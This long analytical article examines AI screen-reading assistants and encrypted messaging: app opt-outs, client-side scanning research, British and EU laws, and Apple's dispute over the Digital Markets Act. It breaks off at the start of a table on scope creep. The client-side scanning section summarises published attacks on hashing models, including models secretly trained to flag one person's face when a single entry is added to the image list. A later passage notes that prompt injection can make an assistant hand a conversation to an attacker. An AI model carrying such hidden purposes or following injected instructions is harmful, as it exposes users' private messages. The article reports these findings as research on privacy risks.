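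Of the proposals, Private Mode would help Ana most because it would give her some control over Ben's phone. Her app could send a ban on AI access with the encrypted conversation, Ben's app could mark the chat as closed to AI, and his operating system would have to enforce it. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy already applies one member's choice to everyone in a chat, but only for AI functions in the app. Signal's first request is for the part still missing, a mark for AI access that the operating system enforces. Ben could still photograph the screen with another phone, so Private Mode would mainly prevent careless or automatic exposure.

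Consent from everyone is harder to make work. In a group of ten, a member who wanted a summary might need nine approvals, and people who face many such requests tend to approve them without thinking. Asking once, when the group is set up, would be less tiresome, but people would know much less about what they were agreeing to. The demand that anyone affected can question an agent could let Ana find out whenever Ben uses an assistant, which Ben might reasonably consider private.

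### Should users or developers decide?

The companies have said little in public. Smalley reported that Apple did not immediately respond to a request for comment and that Google and Microsoft declined to comment. They may be more open in private. Whittaker is "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple are talking to Signal about how their systems should treat sensitive apps, though she does not mention similar talks with Microsoft.

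In practice, Apple has so far left the choice to users, and there are good reasons for this. Ben owns the phone and knows whether he needs a translation of Ana's message or a description of her photograph. A developer has to set one rule for everyone, and its motives may not be as good as Signal's. Meta, for instance, owns both WhatsApp and an AI agent. If users could not override a ban, Meta could block Siri and Gemini from WhatsApp, allow its own products, and present this as a privacy measure. Other developers might opt out only to keep people inside their apps.

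But Ben's choice also affects Ana, and most people never change a default. A system that relies entirely on users protects only the few who know the list exists, and even their conversations may be exposed if the people they write to don't know about it. Developers are better placed to set a cautious default, because they know that their app holds private conversations and can apply the setting to every participant at once.

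Signal sets the default and lets users change it after a warning, which answers most of the objections on both sides. This would work better with the narrower opt-out Signal is requesting, because users would have fewer reasons to turn the protection off. Fight for the Future's stricter ban would protect someone whose partner or employer pressed them to change the setting, but it would also shut out a blind user who relies on an AI assistant to read. A ban without exceptions is easier to justify for a single conversation whose members have all agreed to it than for an entire app.

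## What does the dispute over client-side scanning teach?

For years, governments, police forces and child-protection groups have asked messaging companies to check content on users' own devices, where encryption does not hide it. Their dispute with security researchers over this practice, called client-side scanning, has produced a detailed commercial design and a series of experiments, and much of this work is relevant to screen-reading assistants.

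Companies that can read their users' messages have long compared pictures on their servers with known images of child sexual abuse. End-to-end encryption prevents this check, so client-side scanning moves it to the phone. If Ana sent Ben a photograph, her app would check it before encrypting it.

### How a scanner decides

A scanner finds known images using perceptual hashes, which are short codes computed so that similar pictures get similar codes. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) compute the codes from images that their staff have confirmed as illegal. The scanner needs only the codes, so nobody has to commit a crime by distributing the images.

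The scanner computes the code of Ana's photograph, h(X), and measures its distance d from each code on the list, h(Xᵢ), for example by counting the bits that differ. It flags the photograph if, for at least one entry:

d(h(X), h(Xᵢ)) ≤ T

The operator chooses the threshold T. A higher threshold catches more cropped or compressed copies, but it also flags more innocent pictures.

A hash list finds only copies of the images on it. To look for new material, a scanner needs a classifier, an AI model trained on examples of both illegal and harmless content. Text is especially hard to judge. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) note that Europol, the EU's police agency, scans text for some 5,000 words related to drugs and guns. They expect that the same list on everyone's phone would flag many law-abiding hunters, gun collectors and writers.

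A scanner's response to a match matters as much as the matching. Child Safety in Europe's *Enabling Child Sexual Abuse Detection in E2EE Spaces* (2025) distinguishes designs that only prevent harm, for instance by warning the user, from designs that report the material to moderators and perhaps the police. Prevention-only designs protect privacy better but give investigators less information for prosecuting offenders or rescuing children.

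### Apple's plan

In August 2021 Apple announced the first client-side scanner intended for a billion devices. It would use a hash function called NeuralHash to check photographs that users were about to store in iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo library. NeuralHash reduces each picture to 96 bits, and Apple would count two pictures as a match only if all 96 bits were the same.

Apple built in several limits. An image could go on the list only if child-protection organisations in two different jurisdictions had supplied it. Cryptography prevented the phone from detecting whether a photograph had matched, and Apple could learn of matches only once an account had about thirty. Apple's servers would then gain access to low-resolution copies of those photographs and run a second, secret hash function on them. An Apple employee would look at any that still matched before the company reported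 anyone. Users could avoid the scanner by turning off iCloud Photos.

Outsiders soon found an early version of NeuralHash already in iOS 14 and extracted it within about two weeks. Within 48 hours of its publication, anonymous programmers had made harmless pictures whose hashes matched those of other images. Apple postponed the launch that autumn and abandoned the plan in December 2022.

IWF's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025) links the withdrawal to criticism from privacy groups. Abelson and colleagues instead mention the published attacks when they praise Apple for the delay. The criticism and the attacks came at about the same time, so nobody outside Apple can easily separate their effects.

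Apple had announced two other measures on the same day, which Abelson and colleagues think confused the debate. One was a classifier that would warn children before they sent or received a naked picture, and tell the parents of children under 13. It also scans private pictures on the device, but it doesn't send a report to any company or police force.

### The case against scanning every device

Fourteen security researchers, including cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, wrote *Bugs in our Pockets* two months after Apple's announcement. Most of their objections apply to any scanner that reports what it finds.

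Opponents object first to bulk access, because a scanner searches everyone's device without a warrant or suspicion. In the United States, the average wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, which limits how many people the police can listen to. A scanner on every phone removes that limit. According to *When PETs misbehave* (2023), supporters reply that legal content never leaves the device, so law-abiding citizens keep their privacy. That reply is fair if the scanner makes no mistakes and the list it checks against contains only illegal images.

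But Ana cannot check the list, because the law forbids publishing the images and she cannot tell from the codes what they stand for. Apple's rule about two jurisdictions would make it harder for one government to add a political picture, but governments can cooperate. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus both submitted a list.

A scanner also gives attackers new targets. They could bribe or hack the people who compile the list or the company's staff, or hack the servers that send out updates. French and Dutch police once took over EncroChat, a chat app used by drug dealers, by getting its update server to distribute an altered version. In 2009 China ordered PC makers to install Green Dam, a supposed pornography filter that also looked for political keywords. A bug in it let any website a user visited take control of the computer.

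Finally, the limits on a scanner's purpose are weak because most of them are set by policy. With a small change to its software, Apple could have lowered the threshold of thirty matches or checked photographs that users weren't uploading. Scope creep, the extension of a system beyond its original purposes, might require only a new entry on the list.

Abelson and colleagues conclude that no design offers the police substantial benefits without undue risk to everyone else. Part of that conclusion is a forecast of how governments would behave, which no experiment can settle. But researchers can test how easily people evade a scanner and whether someone could secretly repurpose it.

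### What the experiments found

Scanning based on perceptual hashes turned out to be easy to evade. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested five perceptual hash algorithms, including Facebook's PDQ. For each algorithm, they tried to alter 10,000 images whose hashes were on a list so that the images looked almost the same but no longer matched. They succeeded with every image for four of the algorithms and with all but one for the fifth. The altered copies of a single image also had very different hashes, so adding some of them to the list would not catch the rest.

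Apple's hash function, NeuralHash, did no better. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted it from a Mac and changed the hashes of all 10,000 pictures they tried. Apple required all 96 bits to match, so changing one bit was enough to evade detection. Some routine edits also changed the hashes, so evasion did not always take expertise.

Struppek and colleagues then tried the reverse, altering unrelated pictures until their hashes matched an entry in a stand-in for the secret list, which they had made from 20,580 photographs of dogs. This worked for about 91% of 10,000 pictures, though some ended up with visible patches of colour. An attacker could send such pictures to someone to get that person investigated, or to thousands of people to overwhelm the reviewers.

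That result concerns only the hash function. To frame Ana under Apple's plan, an attacker would have had to get about thirty such pictures into her photo library, defeat a second function that nobody outside Apple could examine, and fool a human reviewer. The evasion results are harder to answer, because a picture that fails to match never reaches those later checks.

The most troubling experiment showed that a scanner can have a hidden second purpose. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023), Jain, Creţu and colleagues at Imperial College London trained ten hashing models to recognise copies of listed images. They also secretly trained each model to recognise one person's face. The models flagged a median of 67% of photographs of that person not used in training, compared with about 1% for ordinary models.

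The models showed little outward sign of the second purpose. They were as good as the ordinary models at finding copies, and could not recognise anyone other than the target. In a simulated scanner they raised about as many false alarms as the ordinary models, roughly 2,800 per million pictures. Adding one entry to the list, which would look like any other illegal image, was often enough to activate the face search. An auditor with photographs of the target could discover the face search, but would have to know whom to look for.

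Jain and colleagues started from a model that had won a Facebook competition for finding copied images, not from NeuralHash. Their scenario also requires an attacker who can supply the algorithm, add an entry to the list and see the flagged pictures. A government that ordered companies to use its own scanner might be able to do all three.

Corrupting the list without touching the algorithm takes more work. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) shows that an attacker who altered about 5% of the entries could use a scanner somewhat like a hidden camera in a chosen place, with success rates above 40%. That would mean altering 250,000 entries on a list of five million, roughly the size of NCMEC's. The paper also reports that making a scanner harder to misuse this way is likely to make it worse at finding illegal images.

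Later work has not removed these weaknesses. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) still lists false matches, manipulated pictures and tampering with software on the device among the problems of perceptual hashing, and describes human checks as important when the stakes are high. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) presents DualShield, which strengthens existing hash functions against evasion without retraining them. DualShield did not make NeuralHash match unrelated pictures, but it did not fix a version of PDQ that already matched them every time in the tested configuration. Part of the method alters a picture before publication, which cannot help with abuse images that are already circulating.

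### Why rare targets produce false alarms

Even without an attacker, a scanner that checks everything can flag far more harmless items than illegal ones. Suppose, for illustration, that people send one billion items a day and one in a million, or 1,000, is illegal. A scanner that detects 90% of illegal items and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would flag 900 illegal items and about one million harmless ones each day.

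Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

False alarms: 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

The scanner correctly classifies about 99.9% of the items it checks, but only about one in 1,100 of its flags is correct. Illegal items are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless items produces far more false alarms than correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

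A large company could afford to check a million flags a day. At ten seconds each, this would take about 350 people working full time. The bigger problem is privacy, because strangers would look at a million harmless private items each day.

Whether 0.1% is realistic depends on the system. Jain and colleagues estimated from their tests that, at the strictest settings they tried, a scanner on WhatsApp would wrongly flag between 1 million and 175 million of 4.5 billion images a day, or 0.02% to 4%. NeuralHash probably made far fewer accidental errors, since it required an exact match. Abelson and colleagues show two pairs of different pictures, from a collection of 14 million, that have the same NeuralHash. Classifiers that look for new material usually have to make harder judgements than copy detectors do.

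Requiring about thirty matches, as Apple planned, also helps. If each photograph has a 0.1% chance of a false match and the errors are independent, someone with 10,000 photographs would have ten false matches on average and about a one in four million chance of reaching thirty. But someone with 30,000 photographs would reach thirty about half the time, so the threshold protects people with large libraries only if the hash function is very accurate. Someone who alters pictures to match would have to plant about thirty of them instead of one.

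### The case for scanning

Two British officials replied to the critics in detail in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). Ian Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at its parent agency, GCHQ. They state that the paper is not government policy.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson think the debate has focused too narrowly on offenders who swap known abuse images. They describe seven kinds of harm, including grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online, and the viral sharing of abuse images by people who are disgusted or think them funny. The right safeguard depends on the harm. For grooming, they suggest a language model on the child's phone that warns of a dangerous conversation and encourages the child to report it. Nothing would reach a moderator unless the child agreed.

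They point out that a false match would not go straight to the police. A company moderator would look at it first, then NCMEC, then the national police agency. A picture altered to match would have to deceive all of them. This addresses the fear of automatic accusations, but not the objection that strangers would see innocent people's pictures.

They propose that the child-protection organisations agree on one set of images for the secret list and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Phones would reject any list that did not match the fingerprint, and independent auditors could inspect the images. This would make it much harder to add a political picture secretly. It would not stop the attack that Jain and colleagues published a year later, because that attack hides the second purpose in the algorithm and adds an entry that looks illegal. The company's moderator would be a better safeguard,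 provided that flagged pictures went to the company first, because the moderator would see an ordinary photograph of somebody's face and reject it.

They accept that offenders could alter their own apps to avoid the scanner, but argue that this matters mainly when offenders send images to each other, because a child who is being groomed has no reason to disable a safeguard. This is a good argument for software that warns children, but a weaker one for a scanner meant to catch the most committed offenders.

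The officials and IWF also stress that encryption makes child abuse harder to detect. In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC. That year, police in the UK arrested or formally interviewed more than 6,500 people for offences related to child abuse and safeguarded more than 8,700 children, though Levy and Robinson could not establish how many of these cases began with a report. After Meta introduced end-to-end encryption on Messenger in December 2023, reports fell by about 40%, or 6.9 million, in a year, according to IWF. IWF attributes the drop to weaker detection, not to less abuse.

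IWF proposes a more limited scanner called upload prevention. The phone compares a file with IWF's list before encryption and blocks it if it matches. At least two people review each image before it goes on the list. No moderator sees the user's file, and nobody sends a report. In IWF's *How Upload Prevention Protects Children Online* (2025), its chief executive, Kerry Smith, says this works "without breaking encryption or compromising user privacy".

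The privacy claim is largely convincing if the whole check happens on the phone. A false match would block Ana's photograph without triggering an investigation, and a hidden face search would not report its results to anyone. Some versions send a protected query to a server, which users would also have to trust. A later update could make the phone report matches, so users would depend on the company not to make that change.

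IWF also calls the method proven in encrypted services, but its examples are malware checks and software that generates link previews. These show that an app can inspect content before encrypting it, but not that a scanner on phones would stop offenders who alter images. Blocking would probably work better against viral sharing, because most people who forward a picture have no reason to disguise it. Levy and Robinson think viral sharing causes many of the reports to NCMEC. IWF accepts that no single method is perfect, and its *Separating fact from fiction* recommends combining several.

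### How far the comparison with assistants holds

A scanner and a screen-reading assistant can read the same message at the same moment, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Client-side scanner | Screen-reading assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what it looks for | A third party | Its user |
| What it reads | Usually items that someone is about to send or upload | Whatever is on the screen, and in some products stored messages |
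| What it can recognise | Copies of listed images, or the categories a classifier has learnt | Almost anything a user can ask about |
| When it runs | On every item | On request, or continuously in a recorder such as Recall |
| Who learns the result | Moderators and perhaps police; only the user, if it just blocks | The user, and in some products the company |
| Can the owner of the device refuse it? | Only if the design allows it | Usually |

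The most important difference between client-side scanners and AI assistants is whom the software serves. Abelson and colleagues contrast antivirus programs, which protect the user, with scanners, which act against the user. By this test, an assistant is like antivirus. When Ben asks for a summary of Ana's message, the result goes to Ben, who was entitled to read the message anyway. Objections to software that reports on a phone's owner therefore do not apply to ordinary assistants, and calling them scanners is misleading.

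But an assistant serves its user only while it follows the user's instructions. An attacker can use prompt injection to make it follow theirs instead, much as an altered picture can make a scanner flag an innocent person. In both cases the attacker sends the device something that they expect its software to misinterpret. The scanner's error could lead to a false accusation, while the assistant's could give the attacker the conversation itself.

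Both also need software that reads plaintext on the device. Abelson and colleagues consider a scanner inside a single app the easiest to escape, because people can change apps, and one inside the operating system the most dangerous, because it could watch every app. Apple, Google and Microsoft already build assistants into their operating systems. Levy and Robinson argue that scanners add little new risk because the makers of operating systems already have more powerful access. They do have that access, but a scanner, like an assistant, would use it routinely.

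An assistant can interpret far more than a scanner. A scanner that checks images against a hash list of abuse images cannot detect that Ana's medical test came back positive, but an assistant can read the message containing her result, explain it and connect it with a clinic appointment. To hide a face search in a scanner, the Imperial College researchers had to train a model on about 100 photographs of a person. A company that wanted its assistant to look for a topic might only have to add a sentence to the assistant's standing instructions.

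This also changes what an audit can achieve. An auditor can try to determine whether a copy detector does anything except detect copies, although the Imperial College study shows how hard that is. The same question makes little sense for an assistant, because it is meant to describe whatever is on the screen. The auditor would instead have to check when the assistant reads the screen, whose instructions it follows and where the results go.

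Some of these things are easier to check in an assistant than in a scanner, because a scanner's list has to stay secret, while an assistant doesn't need secret instructions for its ordinary work. If the assistant runs in a private cloud with a public log of its software, outsiders could notice a version that sent reports to somebody else. They might miss the change if the new instruction arrived as a setting that the log did not cover. Trail of Bits found a similar gap in WhatsApp's system, and Meta then closed it.

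Today's assistants would also make poor scanners. One that reads the screen only on request never sees most messages, and running a large AI model on every item would take far more computing power than comparing short codes. The problem of false alarms would remain, and the error rate would probably be higher, because deciding whether a conversation is criminal is harder than recognising a copy. Offenders could switch to a device without an assistant or plant text to mislead it, so the assistant would most reliably watch people who had taken no precautions.

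Continuous recorders are closer to a scanner because they already index everything on the screen. Apple's plan would have needed a new list or new software to search for another kind of picture, whereas someone with access to a Recall index would only have to type a new search term.

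## What could governments demand of these assistants?

Searching Ben's Recall index for a new term takes seconds, but a government needs a legal power to do it and sometimes needs the company to build something. Officials could ask for records that an assistant has already stored. They could also require the company to add a function that detects certain content, or secretly order it to weaken a protection. Competition authorities can make a company give rivals the access its assistant has, which isn't meant as surveillance but changes who may read Ana's message.

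| Demand | Laws that could support it | What the provider would have to build | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over stored captures or cloud records | Search warrants; the US Stored Communications Act; the EU's e-Evidence Regulation | Nothing, if it holds readable records | Yes, for cloud accounts and chatbot conversations; no public case involves screen captures |
| Add a detection function | A British bill in preparation; in the EU, a proposed regulation on child sexual abuse | A detector in the operating system or app and, under the British plan, an age check | Not in an assistant; Britain has promised to legislate |
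| Weaken a protection in secret | Britain's Investigatory Powers Act; China's Counter-Terrorism Law | Altered software, or a way to get at the keys | Britain reportedly ordered Apple to do this for encrypted backups in 2025 |
| Open the assistant's access to other companies | The EU's Digital Markets Act | Interfaces and permissions for rival assistants | The Commission insists on it; Apple has kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU |

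### Records that already exist

Investigators who have seized Ben's laptop can search it with an ordinary warrant. If he uses Recall, they also need his sign-in, and some countries can compel him to help. In Britain, refusing a formal demand for a password is a crime.

Investigators seek records on a company's servers from the company itself. American police use warrants under the Stored Communications Act. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

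The company doesn't have to build anything, and what it can hand over depends on what it has kept. An order for Ben's Gemini account could produce 18 months of chats, including any screens he shared. An order for what Apple's Private Cloud Compute processed last week should produce nothing. But the Siri app's saved conversations sync through iCloud, and Apple has not said whether it can read them.

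In October 2025, Forbes reported what it called the first known US warrant for OpenAI user data. An undercover agent in a child abuse investigation had learnt what a suspect typed into ChatGPT, and investigators wanted to identify the account holder. The suspect had entered the prompts himself, so the case did not involve screen reading.

Courts can also override the retention period in a company's privacy notice. In May 2025 the judge in The New York Times's civil copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. The order lasted until September and covered the private conversations of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Data that a service never writes to disk is harder to obtain this way, because the company would first have to change its software.

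### Britain's secret orders to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can serve a company with a technical capability notice. The notice requires the company to maintain the ability to help with warrants, which can include removing encryption that it has applied. The company is not allowed to reveal that it has received a notice.

In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice the month before. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of what a user keeps in iCloud, including phone backups. The notice reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple didn't build the access, and two weeks after the report it stopped offering the setting in Britain. This left British users' backups encrypted with keys that Apple holds and can use under a warrant.

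Apple also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. In April 2025 the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" that would have exposed Americans' data. But in October the Financial Times reported that the British government had served a second notice in September, limited to British users' backups.

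This was the publicly known status of the orders at the end of 2025. The government neither confirms nor denies such notices, so outsiders depend on leaks, the tribunal and remarks by foreign officials, and a later change could easily go unannounced.

The order matters for assistants first because of the copies of messages in backups. A phone backup can include message histories and whatever apps have saved, so Ana's message may be readable in Ben's backup even if nobody tampers with the assistant. An order aimed at the assistant itself would be harder to carry out secretly, because any version of the cloud software that copied messages would have to appear in Apple's public log. A state could better avoid that disclosure by ordering a change to the software on the phone, which decides what to upload. Outsiders can inspect that software only by reverse-engineering it.

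China has a broader power. Article 18 of its Counter-Terrorism Law requires telecom and internet companies to give the authorities technical interfaces and help with decryption, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an article on the community site anoni.net. In India, a court or other competent authority can order a large messaging service to identify who first sent a message, but only in cases of serious crime and where no less intrusive means would work. The service does not have to disclose the content.

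### Britain's plan to block nude images

The most developed demand for detection on people's own devices is also British, and it began as persuasion. In December 2025 the government published a strategy on violence against women and girls that aimed to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images. The Financial Times reported that officials had considered making nudity detection compulsory on devices sold in Britain, but had decided to encourage companies instead for the time being.

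In June 2026, after six months of encouragement, ministers gave Apple and Google three months to switch on built-in features, or find other technical means, to detect and block nude images on children's devices. They said they would legislate if the companies failed to do so, threatened fines, and said they would explore criminal liability for technology executives as a last resort.

On 8 September Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the House of Commons that the companies had made "significant commitments" but that these did not match the scale of the crisis. She promised an Act of Parliament but gave no date, according to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images*. If the companies ship the protections while officials are drafting the bill, the government will reconsider whether it needs the bill.

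The UK Government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, published the next day, gives three principles for the law:

- Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send a nude image, on any function of the device, including the camera and other companies' apps.
- The filter should be on by default, so that parents have nothing to set up.
- An adult should be able to lift the block only by going through a robust age check.

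Neither iOS nor Android blocks nude images across the whole device. Apple's nudity protection for children, which dates from 2021, now works with some other companies' apps. Apple told British officials how it planned to strengthen this protection. Google said it was pleased with the progress and stressed privacy and access to information.

The ban on viewing would demand the most from the companies. To enforce it in Signal or WhatsApp, software on the phone would have to check each picture after decryption and before display. Apps could call a system function to do this, as some already do with Apple's, but every app would have to cooperate. The government is separately exploring a law for apps that children use. Alternatively, the operating system could check everything it draws, which would mean continuously reading the screen for a category of content that the state has chosen.

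The case for the plan is that children now make many abuse images themselves, often because an adult has tricked or threatened them. According to the government, the Internet Watch Foundation found images made by children in 91% of its 2024 reports of online child sexual abuse. A scanner that looks for known images cannot recognise a new one, but a block in the camera would act before the picture is taken, and so before an extortionist could use it to threaten the child.

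Report Remove, the foundation's service for children who want a picture taken offline, received 19 sextortion reports in 2022 and 394 in 2025, and it received more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Part of that rise may reflect more children knowing about the service, but a twentyfold increase in three years is hard to explain by publicity alone. Nandy also told MPs that around 9,000 child sexual abuse offences a year involve an online element. The NSPCC, Britain's main child-protection charity, urged the government to act quickly, and the Conservative opposition called the plan a "huge practical step" but vague on detail.

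Critics mostly accept the aim. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called client-side scanning "the least evil approach" but warned that it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, objected to what it described as digital ID checks and surveillance software. The companies said that scanning could wrongly flag ordinary pictures, such as holiday photos or one that a patient sends to a doctor. An adult who declined the age check would face those errors permanently, because the phone would treat them as a child.

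The age check may also fail at its main task. The Next Web notes that testers got past Australia's ban on social media for under-16s at the first age check, and a child can borrow an adult's phone.

As described so far, the plan would have the phone block a picture without reporting anyone, which avoids the worst feature of Apple's abandoned photo scanner. Ministers have not said whether the bill will forbid reporting, and they haven't settled which devices it will cover. If Parliament wrote the single category and a ban on reporting into the Act, a later government would have to go back to Parliament to change either, but if the bill left the categories to regulations, a minister could add one with much less scrutiny.

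### The EU's child sexual abuse regulation

The EU has argued over a similar demand for four and a half years. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, which opponents call "Chat Control". The original proposal would have required online services to detect abuse material, including in end-to-end encrypted messages through client-side scanning. Both the Parliament and the member states eventually refused this.

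The Parliament's 2023 position kept compulsory detection orders, but only against particular users and with a court's approval. The member states, meeting as the Council, did not agree on a position until 26 November 2025. Agence Europe's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reports that they removed the compulsory orders and kept voluntary scanning, and that the home affairs commissioner, Magnus Brunner, was disappointed by the weakened text. The Council's version would also require the Commission to examine within three years whether to bring back compulsory detection.

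#### The interim law

Since December 2020, EU privacy rules have barred messaging services from searching private messages unless a law exempts them. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary law, separate from the proposal, that exempted searches for child abuse material. The EU extended it in 2024, and it needed another extension by 3 April 2026.

On 26 March the Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exemption, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and the exemption lapsed. Catherine De Bolle, the head of Europol, had "grave concerns" about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. The EPP Group, the largest in the Parliament, claimed in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*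 that as many as 55,000 reports a day were being lost as a result of the lapse.

That figure comes to about 20 million reports a year, roughly what NCMEC received from the whole world in 2024, so the loss within the EU must have been far smaller. The group's other figures are a better measure of how much the police rely on this scanning. It says that up to 99% of reports have come from the platforms' voluntary searches and that four in five investigations began with a report.

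The Council then sent the law back to the Parliament for a second reading, where rejecting the Council's text required an absolute majority of 360 votes. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text and 276 to keep it, so the rejection failed. Members did amend the text to exclude "communications to which end-to-end encryption is ...", according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026).

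The wording covers both moments at which client-side scanning works. A scanner on Ana's phone would read her message when encryption *will be* applied, and a scanner on Ben's phone would read it when encryption *has been* applied. An assistant reads the screen at the same two moments.

The Council accepted the amendment on 23 July, and the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 is valid until 3 April 2028. France consented but complained, in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), that the wording was very broad. It wanted the EU to wait for an expert group on encryption, which was due to propose a technological roadmap in November. According to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026), the Council also noted that accepting the exclusion in the interim law did not commit it to doing so in the permanent one.

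#### The permanent law

The permanent regulation under negotiation would cover encrypted communications, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), a note of 22 June, but it would not weaken encryption or create any duty to decrypt data or provide access to it. An encrypted service could therefore still have other duties, such as reporting abuse that it learns of, but could not be made to scan messages. Press reports that encrypted content is provisionally out of scope are less exact.

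The two sides remain far apart on everything else concerning private messages. At least nine governments want providers to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November summarised by the anoni.net article. France and Hungary called grooming a red line. The Parliament wants to allow searches only for known material, against specific users and with a judge's prior approval. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reported that a round of talks on 29 September ended without agreement on this point.

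According to the cable, Ireland, which chairs the Council this half-year, then considered bypassing the Parliament's negotiators and going directly to the leaders of its political groups. Ireland denied having contacted the group leaders. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that the Parliament was holding firm because any text allowing mass surveillance would be illegal and would fail in court (Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026).

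The protection of encryption came back into question in late November. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked Irish proposal to drop the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let providers scan messages on the device before encryption. Scanning would still be voluntary, so Signal could decline. Meta, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yubo already choose to scan unencrypted messages, and Meta would have to decide whether to scan WhatsApp messages too.

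On 1 December, nearly 600 security and privacy scientists published an open letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Patrick Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposal. Researchers had made a similar protest against voluntary scanning when the member states agreed on their position, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts*.

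The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to settle a mandate for the final round, which Breyer had expected them to approve. Reuter, writing that afternoon, reported no result and called a deal far from certain. By then negotiators were discussing a combination of voluntary scanning and broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, arguing that adding targeted measures to mass surveillance is not a compromise between the two. The next three-way talks (a trilogue) are due on 8 December. If the talks fail, the interim law continues until April 2028.

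None of this is aimed at AI assistants. The interim law exempts messaging services, and an assistant that reads WhatsApp on Ben's screen is not acting as one. But the Council's June note would extend voluntary searches to hosting services, which store files for their users. If Ben shares a screenshot of an encrypted chat with an assistant, the screenshot may end up in an account with such a service. A court might have to decide whether a protection for encrypted "communications" would still cover the message in that screenshot.

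### Opening Siri's access to rivals

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, very large platform companies must let competitors use the same operating system functions as the companies' own services. The companies may protect the system's security, but only with necessary and proportionate measures. MacRumors (2026) reports that the Commission interprets this as requiring Apple to give rival assistants the same underlying iPhone functions as Siri, with the user's consent.

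Apple announced on 8 June that Siri AI would therefore not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple says the Act would expose users to assistants with almost unlimited access to their devices, at a time when attacks on AI systems are growing. It says it designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let other assistants safely use the same features. It offered to launch Siri AI while introducing the intermediary over 18 months. The Commission refused that and every other proposal, and Apple gave no launch date.

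The Commission replied that nothing in the Act stops Apple from launching a product, and that Apple alone had decided to withhold this one. It described the 18-month plan as a request for exemption from the Act, which it could not grant. An official later told the Financial Times that Apple had said little about how the intermediary would work and had concentrated on getting permission to comply late.

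Both accounts can be true. The Commission clearly turned down a period in which Siri would have been the only such assistant on the iPhone, but it did not necessarily reject the idea of an intermediary. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports Apple's claim that its solution would have limited the data that assistants could reach, and that limit would be harder to agree on. If Ben asks a rival assistant when Ana's appointment is, the intermediary could search his messages and pass on one line. The rival would learn little, but it could search only as well as Apple's software allowed. If the rival received the messages themselves, Ben might get a better answer, but another company would have what Ana wrote.

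Apple's behaviour on the Mac weakens its security argument, because it offers Siri AI there in the EU and other companies' software can already get deep access. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* makes this point and says the argument "rings a little hollow". The ChatGPT plug-in for Messages is an example of that access and of why Apple might not want to allow it on the phone, but the Commission thinks users should decide which assistant to trust.

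Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, held talks with the Commission at the end of June and called them constructive. Apple still left out iPhones and iPads in the EU when it released Siri AI in September.

If more assistants had deep access, governments could serve orders on more companies. Any one conversation would not necessarily be more exposed, since Ben would probably use only one assistant. The Act also doesn't obviously prevent the mark that Signal wants, which would let an app block AI. Apple would be treating all assistants alike as long as the mark applied to Siri as well as its rivals.

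### How often do such systems grow?

Opponents of the British and European plans rely heavily on the argument that such systems expand beyond their original purpose. Some have, but others shrank or never started.

| System | Introduced for | What happened later | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanfeed, a web filter run by the British company BT (2004) | Blocking pages with child abuse images | In 2011 a court ordered BT to use it against a site offering pirated films | The filter existed, and a judge could order its use under existing law |
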